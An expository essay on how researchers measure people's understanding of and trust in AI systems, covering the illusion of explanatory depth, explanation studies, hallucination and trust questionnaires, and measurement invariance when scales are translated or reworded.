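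The result has at least two other possible explanations. People rated both statements after each chart in the same format, so anyone impressed by the text could have rated both higher. The text also gave some readers a direct reason for trust. The researchers had told the language model to mention relevant improvements in accuracy, and its explanation of the circuit board reported that such pictures had raised the share of defects inspectors found from 82% to 93%. Readers could find that reassuring without understanding the AI system any better.

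### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often think they understand how something works until they try to explain it. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding from examples of shallow, partial and deep knowledge.
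2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zip and a can opener.
3. They wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, connecting each step to the next by cause and effect.
4. They answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

People rated their understanding lower after writing their explanations than before. They overestimated their understanding more for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta. This makes sense, because people who try to recall the capital of Peru find out immediately whether they know it, but they can mistake a vague picture of a zip for knowledge for years.

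Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, list several proposed reasons for the illusion. People may notice an object's visible parts and forget the hidden ones, or confuse knowing what it does with knowing how it does it. They may also confuse being able to look something up with knowing it. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that illusions of understanding will grow as outside sources, including AI, make information easier to get. All of these could affect how people rate their understanding of an AI system, since users see little besides its answers.

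The usual account of why ratings fall is that trying to explain something exposes gaps in one's knowledge of it. Meyers and colleagues tested this by having 240 people rate their understanding of six devices, explain one and then rate all six again. Ratings also fell for the five devices they had not explained. In a later experiment, with topics that included snow, earthquakes and trade with China, ratings again fell for topics people had not explained. Failing to explain one topic would not expose gaps in knowledge of an unrelated one, so the usual account does not explain these results. Perhaps one failure makes people more modest about everything, or perhaps the illusion is a form of general overconfidence.

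Explaining accounts for only part of the fall in ratings. In two of the experiments, a comparison group copied out a description of a room, and their ratings of understanding fell too. In the first of these, their ratings fell half as much as those of people who explained something. If the invoice team had clerks rate their understanding before and after explaining the tool, it would need a similar comparison group to interpret the change.

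People may also change what they mean by "understanding". A man who says he understands zips may mean that he knows what they are for and can use one. When a researcher asks him to explain the mechanism, he may apply a stricter standard and lower his rating. His first rating would then have been correct by the looser standard, rather than an illusion. To reduce this problem, Meyers and colleagues told people in their second experiment to consider from the start whether they could explain the chain of causes. Ratings still fell, so a change of standard probably does not fully explain the drop. But someone who reads only "I understand how the model works", without such an instruction, has to choose a standard.

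In a study by Chromik and colleagues, described in *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), people who read understandable explanations of an AI system felt that they understood it but did badly when asked to predict its decisions in new cases. *Irresponsible Counselors*, which discusses people who ask language models for advice, argues that a chatbot's fluent, orderly advice can easily make people feel that they understand an issue when they don't, and that people who feel this way are less likely to check the advice.

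### Predicting a system and catching its mistakes

Researchers can test people's understanding instead of asking whether they understand, most often by having them predict what the system will do. But Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) found in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* that neither ratings nor predictions showed which explanations helped people catch errors.

Their participants looked at pictures of 24 meals. For each, a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients, and it was right 75% of the time. One type of explanation showed four meals that the AI considered similar, and the other listed the main ingredients that it had recognised. In the first experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's decisions. In the second, 102 people made their own decisions about the fat, and 65 of them saw the AI's recommendations with both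 types of explanation.

| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI's decision** | | |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| **Making one's own decision** | | |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, people who saw lists of ingredients followed it about half the time, and people who saw similar meals followed it much less often. Their ratings of "I understand how the AI made this recommendation" did not differ significantly between the two types of explanation. Trust was higher for the lists, even though people who saw them followed the AI's mistakes more often.

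Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the two experiments differed because people have to study the explanation to predict an AI's decision, but can easily decide about a meal without reading the explanation. When the researchers had 11 people think aloud while making their own decisions, ten found the similar meals easier to understand and eight preferred them, much like the people who had predicted the AI's decisions. Talking about the explanations had apparently made them pay more attention. This is another reason for the invoice team to interview clerks after they answer, not while they work.

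People may have understood both types of explanation equally well, as their ratings suggested, but found it easier to spot the AI's mistakes from pictures. For example, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with sauce, and four photographs of fries make the mistake fairly obvious. But a team that chose between the explanations by asking which one people understood would have had no reason to prefer the safer one.

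People can even predict a system well and still miss its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 1,250 people, most of whom had help from a model, to estimate the prices of apartments in New York. The model came in four versions, which used either two or eight features of an apartment and either showed people the formula or hid it. The versions gave the same predictions for ordinary apartments, so only the presentation differed.

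People who saw the formula with two features were the best at predicting the model's output. They did not follow its advice any more closely than people who had the hidden model with eight features, although doing so would have improved their estimates. They reported slightly more confidence in its predictions, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, so their stated confidence did not match their behaviour. That difference in confidence was not significant when the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 people and lower prices.

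The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the two extra bathrooms raised its prediction by $700,000. People who saw the formula could have noticed this, but in both experiments they corrected the price less than people who did not see it.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula gave people so much to look at that they overlooked the odd apartment. In a later experiment they added a note pointing out unusual apartments, and the difference essentially disappeared. People who saw the formula also corrected mistakes better when they had made their own estimate before seeing the model. The invoice team could use either idea, for instance by having clerks judge each invoice quickly before the tool shows its flag.

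### Questionnaires about explanations and about AI in general

Some questionnaires avoid the ambiguity of "I understand how the system works" by asking about something narrower. The explanation satisfaction scale, which Robert Hoffman and colleagues proposed in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, asks users about the explanation itself, including whether it is satisfying, detailed enough, complete and useful. They hold that the accuracy of a user's ideas about the system needs separate measures.

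A user can judge whether an explanation is satisfying, but not always whether it is complete. If the note beside a flag lists only that the amount is more than twice the supplier's average, a clerk who has never heard of the rule about bank details may think the explanation is complete.

The System Causability Scale of Andreas Holzinger and colleagues (2020) is similar. "Causability" means how well an explanation helps a person to understand causes. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026), which Holzinger co-wrote, describes the causability scale as a ten-item measure of the perceived quality of explanations and states that it does not measure whether an explanation is causally correct. That limit matters because false explanations can be persuasive. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model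 almost ten times more when a misleading explanation hid its bias than when a truthful one revealed it.

AI literacy scales concern general knowledge and skill. On some, people rate their own abilities, such as recognising when a product uses AI or choosing a suitable tool for a task. The Generative AI Literacy Assessment Test (GLAT) instead has 20 multiple-choice questions. Its developers, Yueqiao Jin and colleagues, found that GLAT scores were better than students' ratings of their own proficiency at predicting how well they did on tasks with a chatbot's help. This is good evidence for testing people where possible. But a clerk could get full marks on GLAT without knowing anything about the invoice tool's two rules.

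Answers about experience with AI also depend on how people read the question. In the experiment with the seven charts, 59% of participants said they used explainable AI tools at least once a week. That is surprisingly high for specialist software, especially since the researchers had excluded people with doctorates to avoid highly specialised participants. Some may have counted any chatbot that explains things. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) recruited 28 students with a general interest in AI research. Of these, 18 chose the highest level of familiarity with language models, but only two reported in-depth knowledge of explainable AI. The students' answers reflected the difference between using a technology often and knowing how it works because the researchers asked about each separately.

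### Rating the accuracy of answers one can't check

Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning that they present false or unsupported statements in fluent, confident prose. The System Hallucination Scale measures how reliable people judge a model's output to be. It has two items, one favourable and one unfavourable, on each of five topics: factual accuracy, sources, logic, deceptive presentation, and how the model responds to guidance. The items on factual accuracy are "The response was factually reliable" and "The LLM frequently generated false or fabricated information".

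Answers run from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and each topic gets two numbers:

score = (favourable answer − unfavourable answer) ÷ 4

consistency = (favourable answer + unfavourable answer) ÷ 4

The score runs from −1 to 1, and consistency should be close to 0. Three users might answer the items on factual accuracy as follows.

| User | Favourable | Unfavourable | Score | Consistency |
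|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed that most answers were false | −2 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Strongly agrees with everything | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Missed every false answer | 2 | −2 | 1 | 0 |

The consistency figure detects users who agree with everything, but not users who missed the errors, because those users' answers are consistent.

Users who don't know the right answer can find it hard to rate factual accuracy. Müller and colleagues largely avoided this problem through the choice of questions. In their study, 193 people each tried two of five chatbots, which produced 386 evaluations. Participants asked each chatbot at least three questions on topics that they knew or could easily check, and at least three trick questions, so they were well placed to notice false answers. One participant asked for a detailed account of the career of a fictional chemist, with quotations from scientific articles criticising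 his work.

Most people don't use chatbots this way, because they ask about things they don't know. If a chatbot answers 20 questions about tax and gets five wrong, an accountant may notice all five errors, while a new freelancer may notice only one. The accountant would then judge that 75% of the answers were right, and the freelancer would judge that 95% were. Their ratings of the same answers would differ because of what they know about tax.

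Müller and colleagues accept this. They write that "a user who cannot detect an error cannot report it", and they define their measure as perceived reliability, which is a judgement rather than a fact about the model. The definition is consistent, but the scale's name could still lead readers to think a score measures how often a model hallucinates. They reply that the well-known System Usability Scale also measures a perception without mentioning it in its name. They also warn against using a high score to advertise a system as reliable.

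The scale's alpha was 0.87. After reverse-scoring, the two items on each topic correlated at 0.65 to 0.79, which suggests that most people read them, since agreeing with everything would have lowered these correlations. Müller and colleagues also point out that people did not choose the five answer options equally often, but this is much weaker evidence of careful reading, because ticking the same option throughout would also produce an uneven pattern.

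The average scores were 0.34 for factual accuracy, 0.18 for sources and 0.09 for deceptive presentation. Müller and colleagues conclude that people found the answers hard to check and the errors hard to recognise. However, the low score for deceptive presentation may partly reflect an awkward item, "False or fabricated information was easy to recognize". People who noticed no false information have no sensible way to answer it. Agreeing with it raises the reliability score, even though it means reporting that the chatbot said false things. Only 61% of the paired answers on this topic were reasonably consistent, the lowest share of the five topics.

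Müller and colleagues deserve credit for saying what evidence they lack. Nobody has compared the scores with an objective count of errors, with scores on trust or usability scales, or with the same people's scores at a later date. Nor has anyone tested whether the items work the same way in different languages. They propose that experts next check the facts in at least 200 recorded conversations. They predict a correlation of at least 0.40 between the scale and factual accuracy, and say that if it is below 0.20, the scale should get a new name or structure. They don't say what to conclude from a correlation of 0.30, but their prediction gives other researchers a clear way to prove the scale's developers wrong.

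### In defence of asking

How well people feel they understand a system can matter even when they are mistaken. A clerk who finds the invoice tool baffling may avoid it or be afraid to overrule it, even if she could predict its flags well. If the team wants to know whether clerks will accept the tool or need reassurance, it should ask how well they feel they understand it. Despite their results, Buçinca and colleagues consider ratings of trust and preference valuable as long as researchers use them alongside measures of performance.

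Ratings and performance sometimes agree. In the meal experiment, people who saw explanations of either type rated their understanding at 3.84, compared with 3.67 for people who saw only recommendations. They also made correct decisions more often, 74% of the time compared with 68%. The ratings therefore reflected the benefit of having an explanation, even though they did not distinguish between the two types.

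Tests of understanding can also mislead. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work out a model's output from its input, and to work out how the output would change if the input changed slightly. People made more mistakes when the tasks required more operations. Someone can understand exactly how a model combines its inputs and still miscalculate the output, so a low score may reflect poor arithmetic or fatigue.

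A test may also cover too little. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (2021) notes that prediction tasks generally don't present a whole model at once, so a person could do well on them and still understand the rest of the model poorly. A quiz can reward recall instead of understanding. If the invoice tool's explanation mentions bank details and the quiz asks whether the tool checks bank details, a clerk can answer correctly by repeating a phrase she read a minute earlier.

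Questions about new cases are harder to answer from memory. The team could ask clerks to predict what the tool will do with the six invoices below. The last column gives the predictions of the clerk who believes the tool flags all large invoices, which he takes to mean anything above £5,000.

| Invoice | Supplier's average | Bank details | What the tool does | What the clerk predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
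| £900 | £400 | Unchanged | Flags it | No flag |
| £9,000 | £8,000 | Unchanged | No flag | Flags it |
| £300 | £350 | Changed | Flags it | No flag |
| £12,000 | £5,000 | Unchanged | Flags it | Flags it |
| £700 | £400 | Unchanged | No flag | No flag |
| £200 | £250 | Unchanged | No flag | No flag |

This clerk might sincerely rate "I understand how the system works" 6 out of 7, but he gets only three of the six predictions right, no better than tossing a coin. The first three invoices reveal his mistake because his idea of the tool leads to different answers from the real rules. He would have got full marks on a quiz made up only of invoices like the last three.

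Six questions are too few to judge an individual's understanding, since 11% of people would get at least five right by guessing. They could be enough to compare the average scores of two large groups, such as clerks with and without explanations. If explanations raised the ratings but not the number of correct predictions, the team could report that clerks felt more comfortable with the tool, but not that they understood it better.

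The team would need a separate question about errors. It could show clerks a £380 invoice for chairs that nobody ordered, from a supplier whose invoices average £400, and ask whether to pay it. A clerk who correctly predicts that the tool won't flag this invoice may still take the lack of a flag to mean that the invoice is fine. Clerks should rate their understanding before they answer any of these questions, because a difficult quiz could lower their ratings, much as trying to explain how a zip works lowers people's ratings of how well they understand it.

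## What happens when a scale is reworded, translated or moved to a new kind of system

Suppose the invoice team has good evidence that its questionnaire measures trust among the clerks in its London office. The company then opens an office in Lisbon, translates the questionnaire into Portuguese and replaces "the system" with "the AI assistant". The London clerks never saw the new statements. Their results are a reason to expect the new version to work, but each change could affect how clerks read the statements.

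### Equal trust, unequal scores

Measurement invariance is the condition that items relate to the construct in the same way in every group or setting that a researcher compares. Researchers test it with a factor model that keeps the ratings in points:

rating = intercept + loading × trust + error

The intercept is the average rating from people at a fixed reference level of trust. The loading is the number of points by which the rating rises when trust rises by one unit. The usual test has three steps, each stricter than the last:

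1. Same structure (configural invariance): the same items reflect the same factors in both groups.
2. Equal loadings (metric invariance): a given rise in trust raises each item's rating by the same amount in both groups.
3. Equal intercepts (scalar invariance): people with the same level of trust give each item the same average rating, whichever group they belong to.

Comparing the groups' average scores requires all three. In the invented example below, clerks in London and Lisbon trust the tool equally. The translator chose the usual dictionary word for "dependable", but the Lisbon clerks use that word only for things that never fail, so they rate the item 1.2 points lower.

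| Item | London | Lisbon |
|---|---|---|
| I can trust the system | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| The system is dependable | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| I am confident in the system | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| The system acts in the office's interests | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Score | 5.0 | 4.7 |

With 300 clerks in each office and scores that typically lie about 1.2 points from the mean, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 0.3 points in only about 2 of every 1,000 surveys. The company would probably conclude, wrongly, that the Lisbon clerks trust the tool less, and a larger survey would make it more confident in that conclusion.

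A study could still compare the effect of explanations in the two offices, because the loadings are equal and the same rise in trust would raise both scores equally. But if the Lisbon clerks all ticked the midpoint for the last item because they thought software couldn't act in anybody's interests, the item's loading in Lisbon would be zero, and the same rise in trust would raise the Lisbon score only three-quarters as much as the London one.

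Researchers run the test by fitting the model to both groups, requiring more of its numbers to be equal in both groups at each step, and checking whether the fit gets worse. In *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*, Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues used this test to compare men and women among 752 British users of language models. They added a fourth step that required the amount of error to be equal too.

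| What must be equal for men and women | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 0.957 | 0.105 |
| Structure and loadings | 0.956 | 0.096 |
| Structure, loadings and intercepts | 0.957 | 0.088 |
| All of these and the amount of error | 0.955 | 0.083 |

Each step passed the test used, which required CFI to fall by less than 0.01 and RMSEA to rise by less than 0.015. RMSEA even improved, because its formula favors models with fewer parameters to estimate. But it started at 0.105, far above the usual limit of 0.06. The model therefore describes men and women about equally well, but it may not describe either group well.

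Yankouskaya and colleagues attributed a similar RMSEA of 0.09, from half of the sample, to chance and the small size of the model. Their simulations don't really support this, because when they generated data from a correct model, 95% of the RMSEA values lay between about 0.05 and 0.08.

The result also applies only to the comparison they made, and it is not evidence about older people, occasional users or other languages. Their respondents were 29 years old on average, and all used a language model almost daily or relied on one significantly.

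### Swapping a word

Researchers often adjust trust scales to suit their studies. Gutzwiller and colleagues counted only reports that had used the Jian scale unaltered, so their count doesn't show how many researchers altered it. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) examines these alterations and warns how easy it is to "violate a validated survey measure by altering components". For each of 63 recent studies, Akyurt recorded separately whether any items were missing and whether the researchers had adapted the items.

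Missing items can change a score by arithmetic alone, as happens when researchers leave out the Jian scale's reverse-scored statements.

The effect of changing the noun in an item is harder to predict. "The system is deceptive" is an odd thing to say about invoice software, and most clerks would probably answer "not at all". If the item is reworded as "The AI is deceptive", it may remind them of news stories about chatbots. The three-item short form of the Jian scale already replaces "the system" with "the AI assistant".

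The invoice team could measure the effect by randomly giving each clerk a questionnaire that calls the tool "the system", "the AI" or "the algorithm". The three groups should trust the tool equally on average before they read the questions. If only the rating for "deceptive" changed, the noun would have altered the meaning of that item. If all the ratings changed together, the noun might have altered the clerks' attitude to the tool, or just made them answer more cautiously. In either case, comparing scores from studies that used different nouns would be unwise.

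### What a translation study can show

*Psychometric properties of the Chinese version* describes how researchers in China adapted the Jian scale in 2021. Two psychology researchers independently translated the items, and the team agreed on one version. A bilingual psychologist translated that version back into English, and the team compared the result with the original. Ten other people then looked for unclear items.

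Back-translation catches outright mistakes. It wouldn't have caught the problem in Lisbon, because the dictionary word for "dependable" would have come back as "dependable".

The answers of 310 people suggested two factors, one with seven items and one with five. The researchers then tested this structure on 508 other people, and it fitted well. Alpha was 0.89 in the first sample and 0.85 in the second. Because the second test used new people, this is good evidence that Chinese respondents' answers divide in much the same way as English speakers' do. The researchers call the result a replication of the original structure, which is not quite right, since Jian and colleagues never ran a factor analysis on the finished items.

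The evidence about what the scores mean is weaker. They correlated at 0.22 with scores on a questionnaire about trust in other people, so the two shared about 5% of their variation. A mild tendency to give favourable answers could produce a correlation of that size. The article also doesn't describe a particular machine that respondents had used or read about, so one person may have rated a lift and another a navigation app.

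No English speakers took part, so the study can't show whether a 5 on the Chinese version means the same as a 5 on the English version. It informally supports the first step of invariance. The article suggests that the translation will help researchers compare cultures, but comparing average scores would require the other two steps.

In *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version*, Coşkun Aslan, Uncular and colleagues (2026) adapted a 12-item questionnaire about dependency on language models and dropped the reverse-scored item that ends "I use it solely as a tool". Totals from the English and Turkish versions therefore have different maximums.

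Another item changed more subtly. In English, respondents say that they turn to the model for support even in decisions they could make themselves with some effort. The Turkish version means roughly that they sometimes do this. An occasional user can agree with that more easily, so equally dependent people might score higher in Turkish.

Tran, El-Haj and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version*, kept all 12 items and found the original two factors in responses from 386 people in Spain. They conclude that the English, Arabic and Spanish results "establish cross-linguistic support for the scale's structure". They are right to limit this claim to structure, because separate analyses of each language can't show that loadings or intercepts are equal.

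### Ranking countries

Ranking countries by their average trust in AI requires equal intercepts across countries. If the averages range from 4.4 to 5.0, one badly translated item like the one in Lisbon could shift a country's average by half that range.

When the test finds such an item, researchers can leave it out or allow its intercept to differ between countries, and compare the countries on the remaining items. Without "dependable", London and Lisbon both average 5.0. This only works if most of the other items work the same way in both places. A survey that asks one question about trust can't be corrected this way, because it has no other items to check the question against. If "AI" makes people think of chatbots in one country and police cameras in another, the average answer won't show it.

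Even a long questionnaire can pass the test and still give misleading results, because the test detects items that behave differently from the rest. If people in one country rated every favourable statement 0.3 points lower because they were reluctant to praise anything, all the intercepts would shift together, and the statistics would be the same as if those people had less trust.

Unfavourable statements can help here, since people who trust AI less should also agree more that it is deceptive, while people who are only reluctant to give praise may not. Researchers could also ask everyone to rate the same imaginary assistant, for example one that gets a quarter of its answers wrong. If people in one country also rated that assistant 0.3 points lower, the gap in the main survey would probably reflect how they use the rating scale.

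### What "the system" refers to

A pilot who rates "The system is dependable" after flying with an autopilot knows roughly what the statement refers to, but with a chatbot it could refer to at least four things.

| What the respondent has in mind | A reason to give a low rating |
|---|---|
| The language model | It invents sources |
| The product | The app loses old conversations |
| The company | It keeps changing its privacy policy |
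| One answer | It contradicted the user's doctor |

Researchers can't tell from a product's name alone which model people are rating. Tran and colleagues asked people to name the language model they used most, and 80.8% named ChatGPT. But ChatGPT is a product, and OpenAI can change the model behind it without changing the name. If trust in ChatGPT fell between two surveys, users might have changed their minds about the same model, or they might have been using a different one.

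Researchers can also word an item about one thing when they mean to measure another. In the questionnaire by Yankouskaya and colleagues, people rate whether their language model will use their feedback to correct errors and biases. According to the article, this item measures whether users think the developers take responsibility. Someone who believes that the model adapts within a conversation but that the company ignores complaints has no good way to answer.

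*The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, by Marvin Kopka and four colleagues, avoids most of this ambiguity by focusing on one piece of advice. One item is "I feel comfortable about following the AI's health advice". Kopka and colleagues doubt that people can meaningfully say whether such an AI "behaves in an underhanded manner", an item on the Jian scale, when they can't see the developer or the data behind it. The narrower question is easier to answer but covers less, since a person can trust a chatbot's advice to rest a sprained ankle and still distrust the chatbot.

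AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks, add more things that a respondent could be rating. An agent that handles invoices may search emails, read bank records and make payments through other software. A clerk might trust it to find an invoice but not to pay one. An item such as "I would let the agent pay invoices of up to £500 without asking me" leaves little doubt about what the clerk is rating, though it comes close to measuring an intention.

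### Adjectives for a chatbot

Several research teams have written new scales instead of adapting old ones. *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* (Shang, Hsieh and Shah, 2024) uses a semantic differential, in which people place an assistant between two opposite adjectives. The final version has 27 pairs, of which eighteen, such as "unreliable" and "reliable", measure cognitive trust and nine, such as "apathetic" and "empathetic", measure affective (emotional) trust.

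In the first study, 151 people each read two short scenarios about a human or AI helper, in settings such as medical diagnosis and tutoring. Shang and colleagues started with 33 word pairs and kept only those that belonged clearly to one of two factors. The part of the scale that measures emotional trust kept "rude–cordial", which is about manners, but lost "malicious–benevolent" and "harmful–well-intentioned", two of its most direct items about goodwill.

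In the second study, 44 people read two conversations in which a lonely user asked a chatbot for help. ChatGPT wrote both sets of replies, one meant to inspire emotional trust and the other not. The warmer replies raised affective trust by 0.95 points, but they also raised cognitive trust by 0.80. Perhaps warmth makes an assistant seem more competent, but a good general impression would also raise both scores, and the scale doesn't separate the two effects.

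The third study, with 168 people, varied competence and warmth separately. Affective ratings helped predict answers to a general trust question even when the analysis controlled for cognitive ratings, whereas ratings of moral qualities from an older scale did not. This is better evidence that the affective part adds information beyond the cognitive part.

The confirmatory factor analysis seems to have tested the two factors on the same answers that had suggested them, which makes it weaker evidence than it looks. Shang and colleagues report it with the second study, which produced 88 sets of ratings. But its 494 degrees of freedom match a two-factor model of all 33 original pairs, not the final 27. Its chi-square of 1,506 and RMSEA of 0.082 imply about 300 sets of ratings, and the first study had 302. With 88 sets, the RMSEA would have been about 0.15.

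In all three studies, participants read about assistants or looked at finished conversations. The researchers checked the scale against a single question about trust, not against anything participants did.

### Medical advice for lay people

Larasati, De Liddo and Motta (2025), in *Human and AI Trust*, developed a 16-item scale for people without expertise in AI, using systems that predict cancer and other health problems as their example. They ran an online survey and focus groups to learn what mattered to people, had experts review the items, and used cognitive interviews to check how members of the public understood them. They then gave the scale more than once and assessed its factor structure, validity and reliability, including stability over time. They conclude that it is reliable and valid for measuring and comparing lay people's trust in medical AI.

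However, Larasati and colleagues measure trust through factors that influence it. One item is about understanding how the system behaves and therefore knowing what it will do next. A patient could understand a system's behaviour well and distrust it for that reason, so the item has the same weakness as the Jian scale's item about familiarity. Larasati and colleagues hope others will adapt the scale to other kinds of AI, and each adaptation would need its own tests.

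The TAIGHA scale also measures lay people's trust in medical AI, but Kopka and colleagues checked it against behaviour. GPT-4.1 wrote 60 candidate items, which a statistical procedure and ten experts reduced to ten. In the main study, 385 people in Britain read a description of someone's symptoms and chose between emergency care, an ordinary appointment and care at home. They then saw advice from a language model and chose again.

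Among the 146 people whose first choice differed from the AI's advice, switching to that advice correlated at 0.35 with the new trust items and at 0.24 with the Jian scale. Kopka and colleagues take this as a sign that a specific scale explains behaviour better than a general one. That is plausible, but a rough test with the published correlations suggests that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 9% of the time.

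The new items also had an advantage because they ask how people feel about following and relying on the advice, and people answered them just after deciding whether to follow it. Someone who has just switched to the AI's recommendation will probably report feeling comfortable with that decision. A stricter comparison would collect the ratings before the second decision.

### Rating what users can't see

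Yankouskaya and colleagues turned a framework for testing language models into eight statements for users to rate. Specialists test models on large sets of questions, but a user sees only a few conversations. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 0 to 10 and their standard deviations, which measure how much the answers varied.

| "I trust my primary LLM will..." (shortened) | Average | Spread | What a user would need in order to check |
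|---|---|---|---|
| Perform well across topics | 7.9 | 1.7 | Answers on topics the user never asks about |
| Comply with relevant laws | 7.7 | 2.0 | Legal knowledge |
| Avoid harmful content | 7.5 | 2.2 | Answers to dangerous requests |
| Explain how it generates responses | 7.3 | 2.1 | Knowledge of how it really generates them |
| Use feedback to fix errors | 7.2 | 2.2 | The company's records |
| Give accurate information | 7.1 | 1.8 | An independent source |
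| Give unbiased, fair responses | 6.8 | 2.4 | Answers given to other people |
| Handle personal data securely | 5.9 | 2.7 | Access to the company's computers |

People disagreed most about data security and fairness, which an individual user can hardly check. Ratings for accuracy and data security correlated at 0.66, the second highest of the 28 correlations between items, although a company could offer a very accurate model and be careless with what users type into it. People may have answered both questions from a general impression. Question order could also have contributed, since the three strongest correlations were among the first three items.

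Yankouskaya and colleagues would reply that their scale measures perceived trustworthiness, and perceptions needn't be correct. This is a fair defence, and a company that has improved its data protection may well want to know whether users have noticed. But every item begins "I trust", which blurs the distinction the scale was supposed to draw between trust and perceived trustworthiness.

The researchers tested the scale's structure, its reliability, its invariance between men and women, and its relations with personality and use. They didn't compare it with another trust scale, with the measured qualities of the models, or with what people did. In the results, they report self-efficacy, a person's confidence in their own abilities, as the personal trait that most strongly predicted higher scores, but in the discussion they explain why it had no association with them. Neither finding would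 give much support to a theory that can explain both.

In *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models*, De Duro, Veltri and colleagues (2025) tested a shorter alternative, the six-item Trust-In-LLMs Index, on 1,000 Americans. Yankouskaya and colleagues describe its two factors as closeness and reliance. Because the index is a questionnaire, it can measure only self-reported reliance.

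### A new scale or an old one?

New scales can leave out questions that make little sense for a chatbot, such as whether it "provides security", and add questions about advice, personal data or fairness. But each new scale starts with almost no evidence behind it, and spreads researchers' efforts across even more scales when dozens already exist. Larasati et al. and Kopka et al. each published a scale for measuring lay people's trust in medical AI within nine months of each other, and both justified their scales partly by the lack of a suitable one for lay people.

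New scales also change. Yankouskaya and colleagues dropped "machine ethics", a topic in their framework, because users couldn't reliably judge it, and used compliance with laws instead. The Turkish and Spanish dependency studies both used the eight-item scale, but they still list "machine ethics" among its topics and call the total a "trust score".

Researchers also cannot simply convert scores from one scale to another. The TAIGHA scale's trust items have a correlation of 0.67 with the Jian scale. Given that correlation and the published spreads, predicting someone's new score from their old one could be off by up to about 1.1 points for 95% of people, on a format that runs only from 1 to 5. The averages of large groups convert more accurately if the two scales are related in the same way in each group.

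Whether to keep an old scale or use one that fits the new system depends on the comparison a researcher wants to make. To find out whether people trust chatbots more than an earlier generation trusted alarms, researchers need the old statements and the old response format, even if some statements sound awkward. For choosing between two versions of a chatbot, a scale that fits the product is better, because users of both versions answer the same questions and past results don't matter.

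If the invoice team replaced its tool with an AI agent, it would want both kinds of comparison. For one round, it could give every clerk the old questionnaire, word for word, and a few new statements about what the agent may do without asking. A random half of the clerks should answer the new statements first, so that the team can tell whether thinking about payments changes the answers to "I can trust the system".
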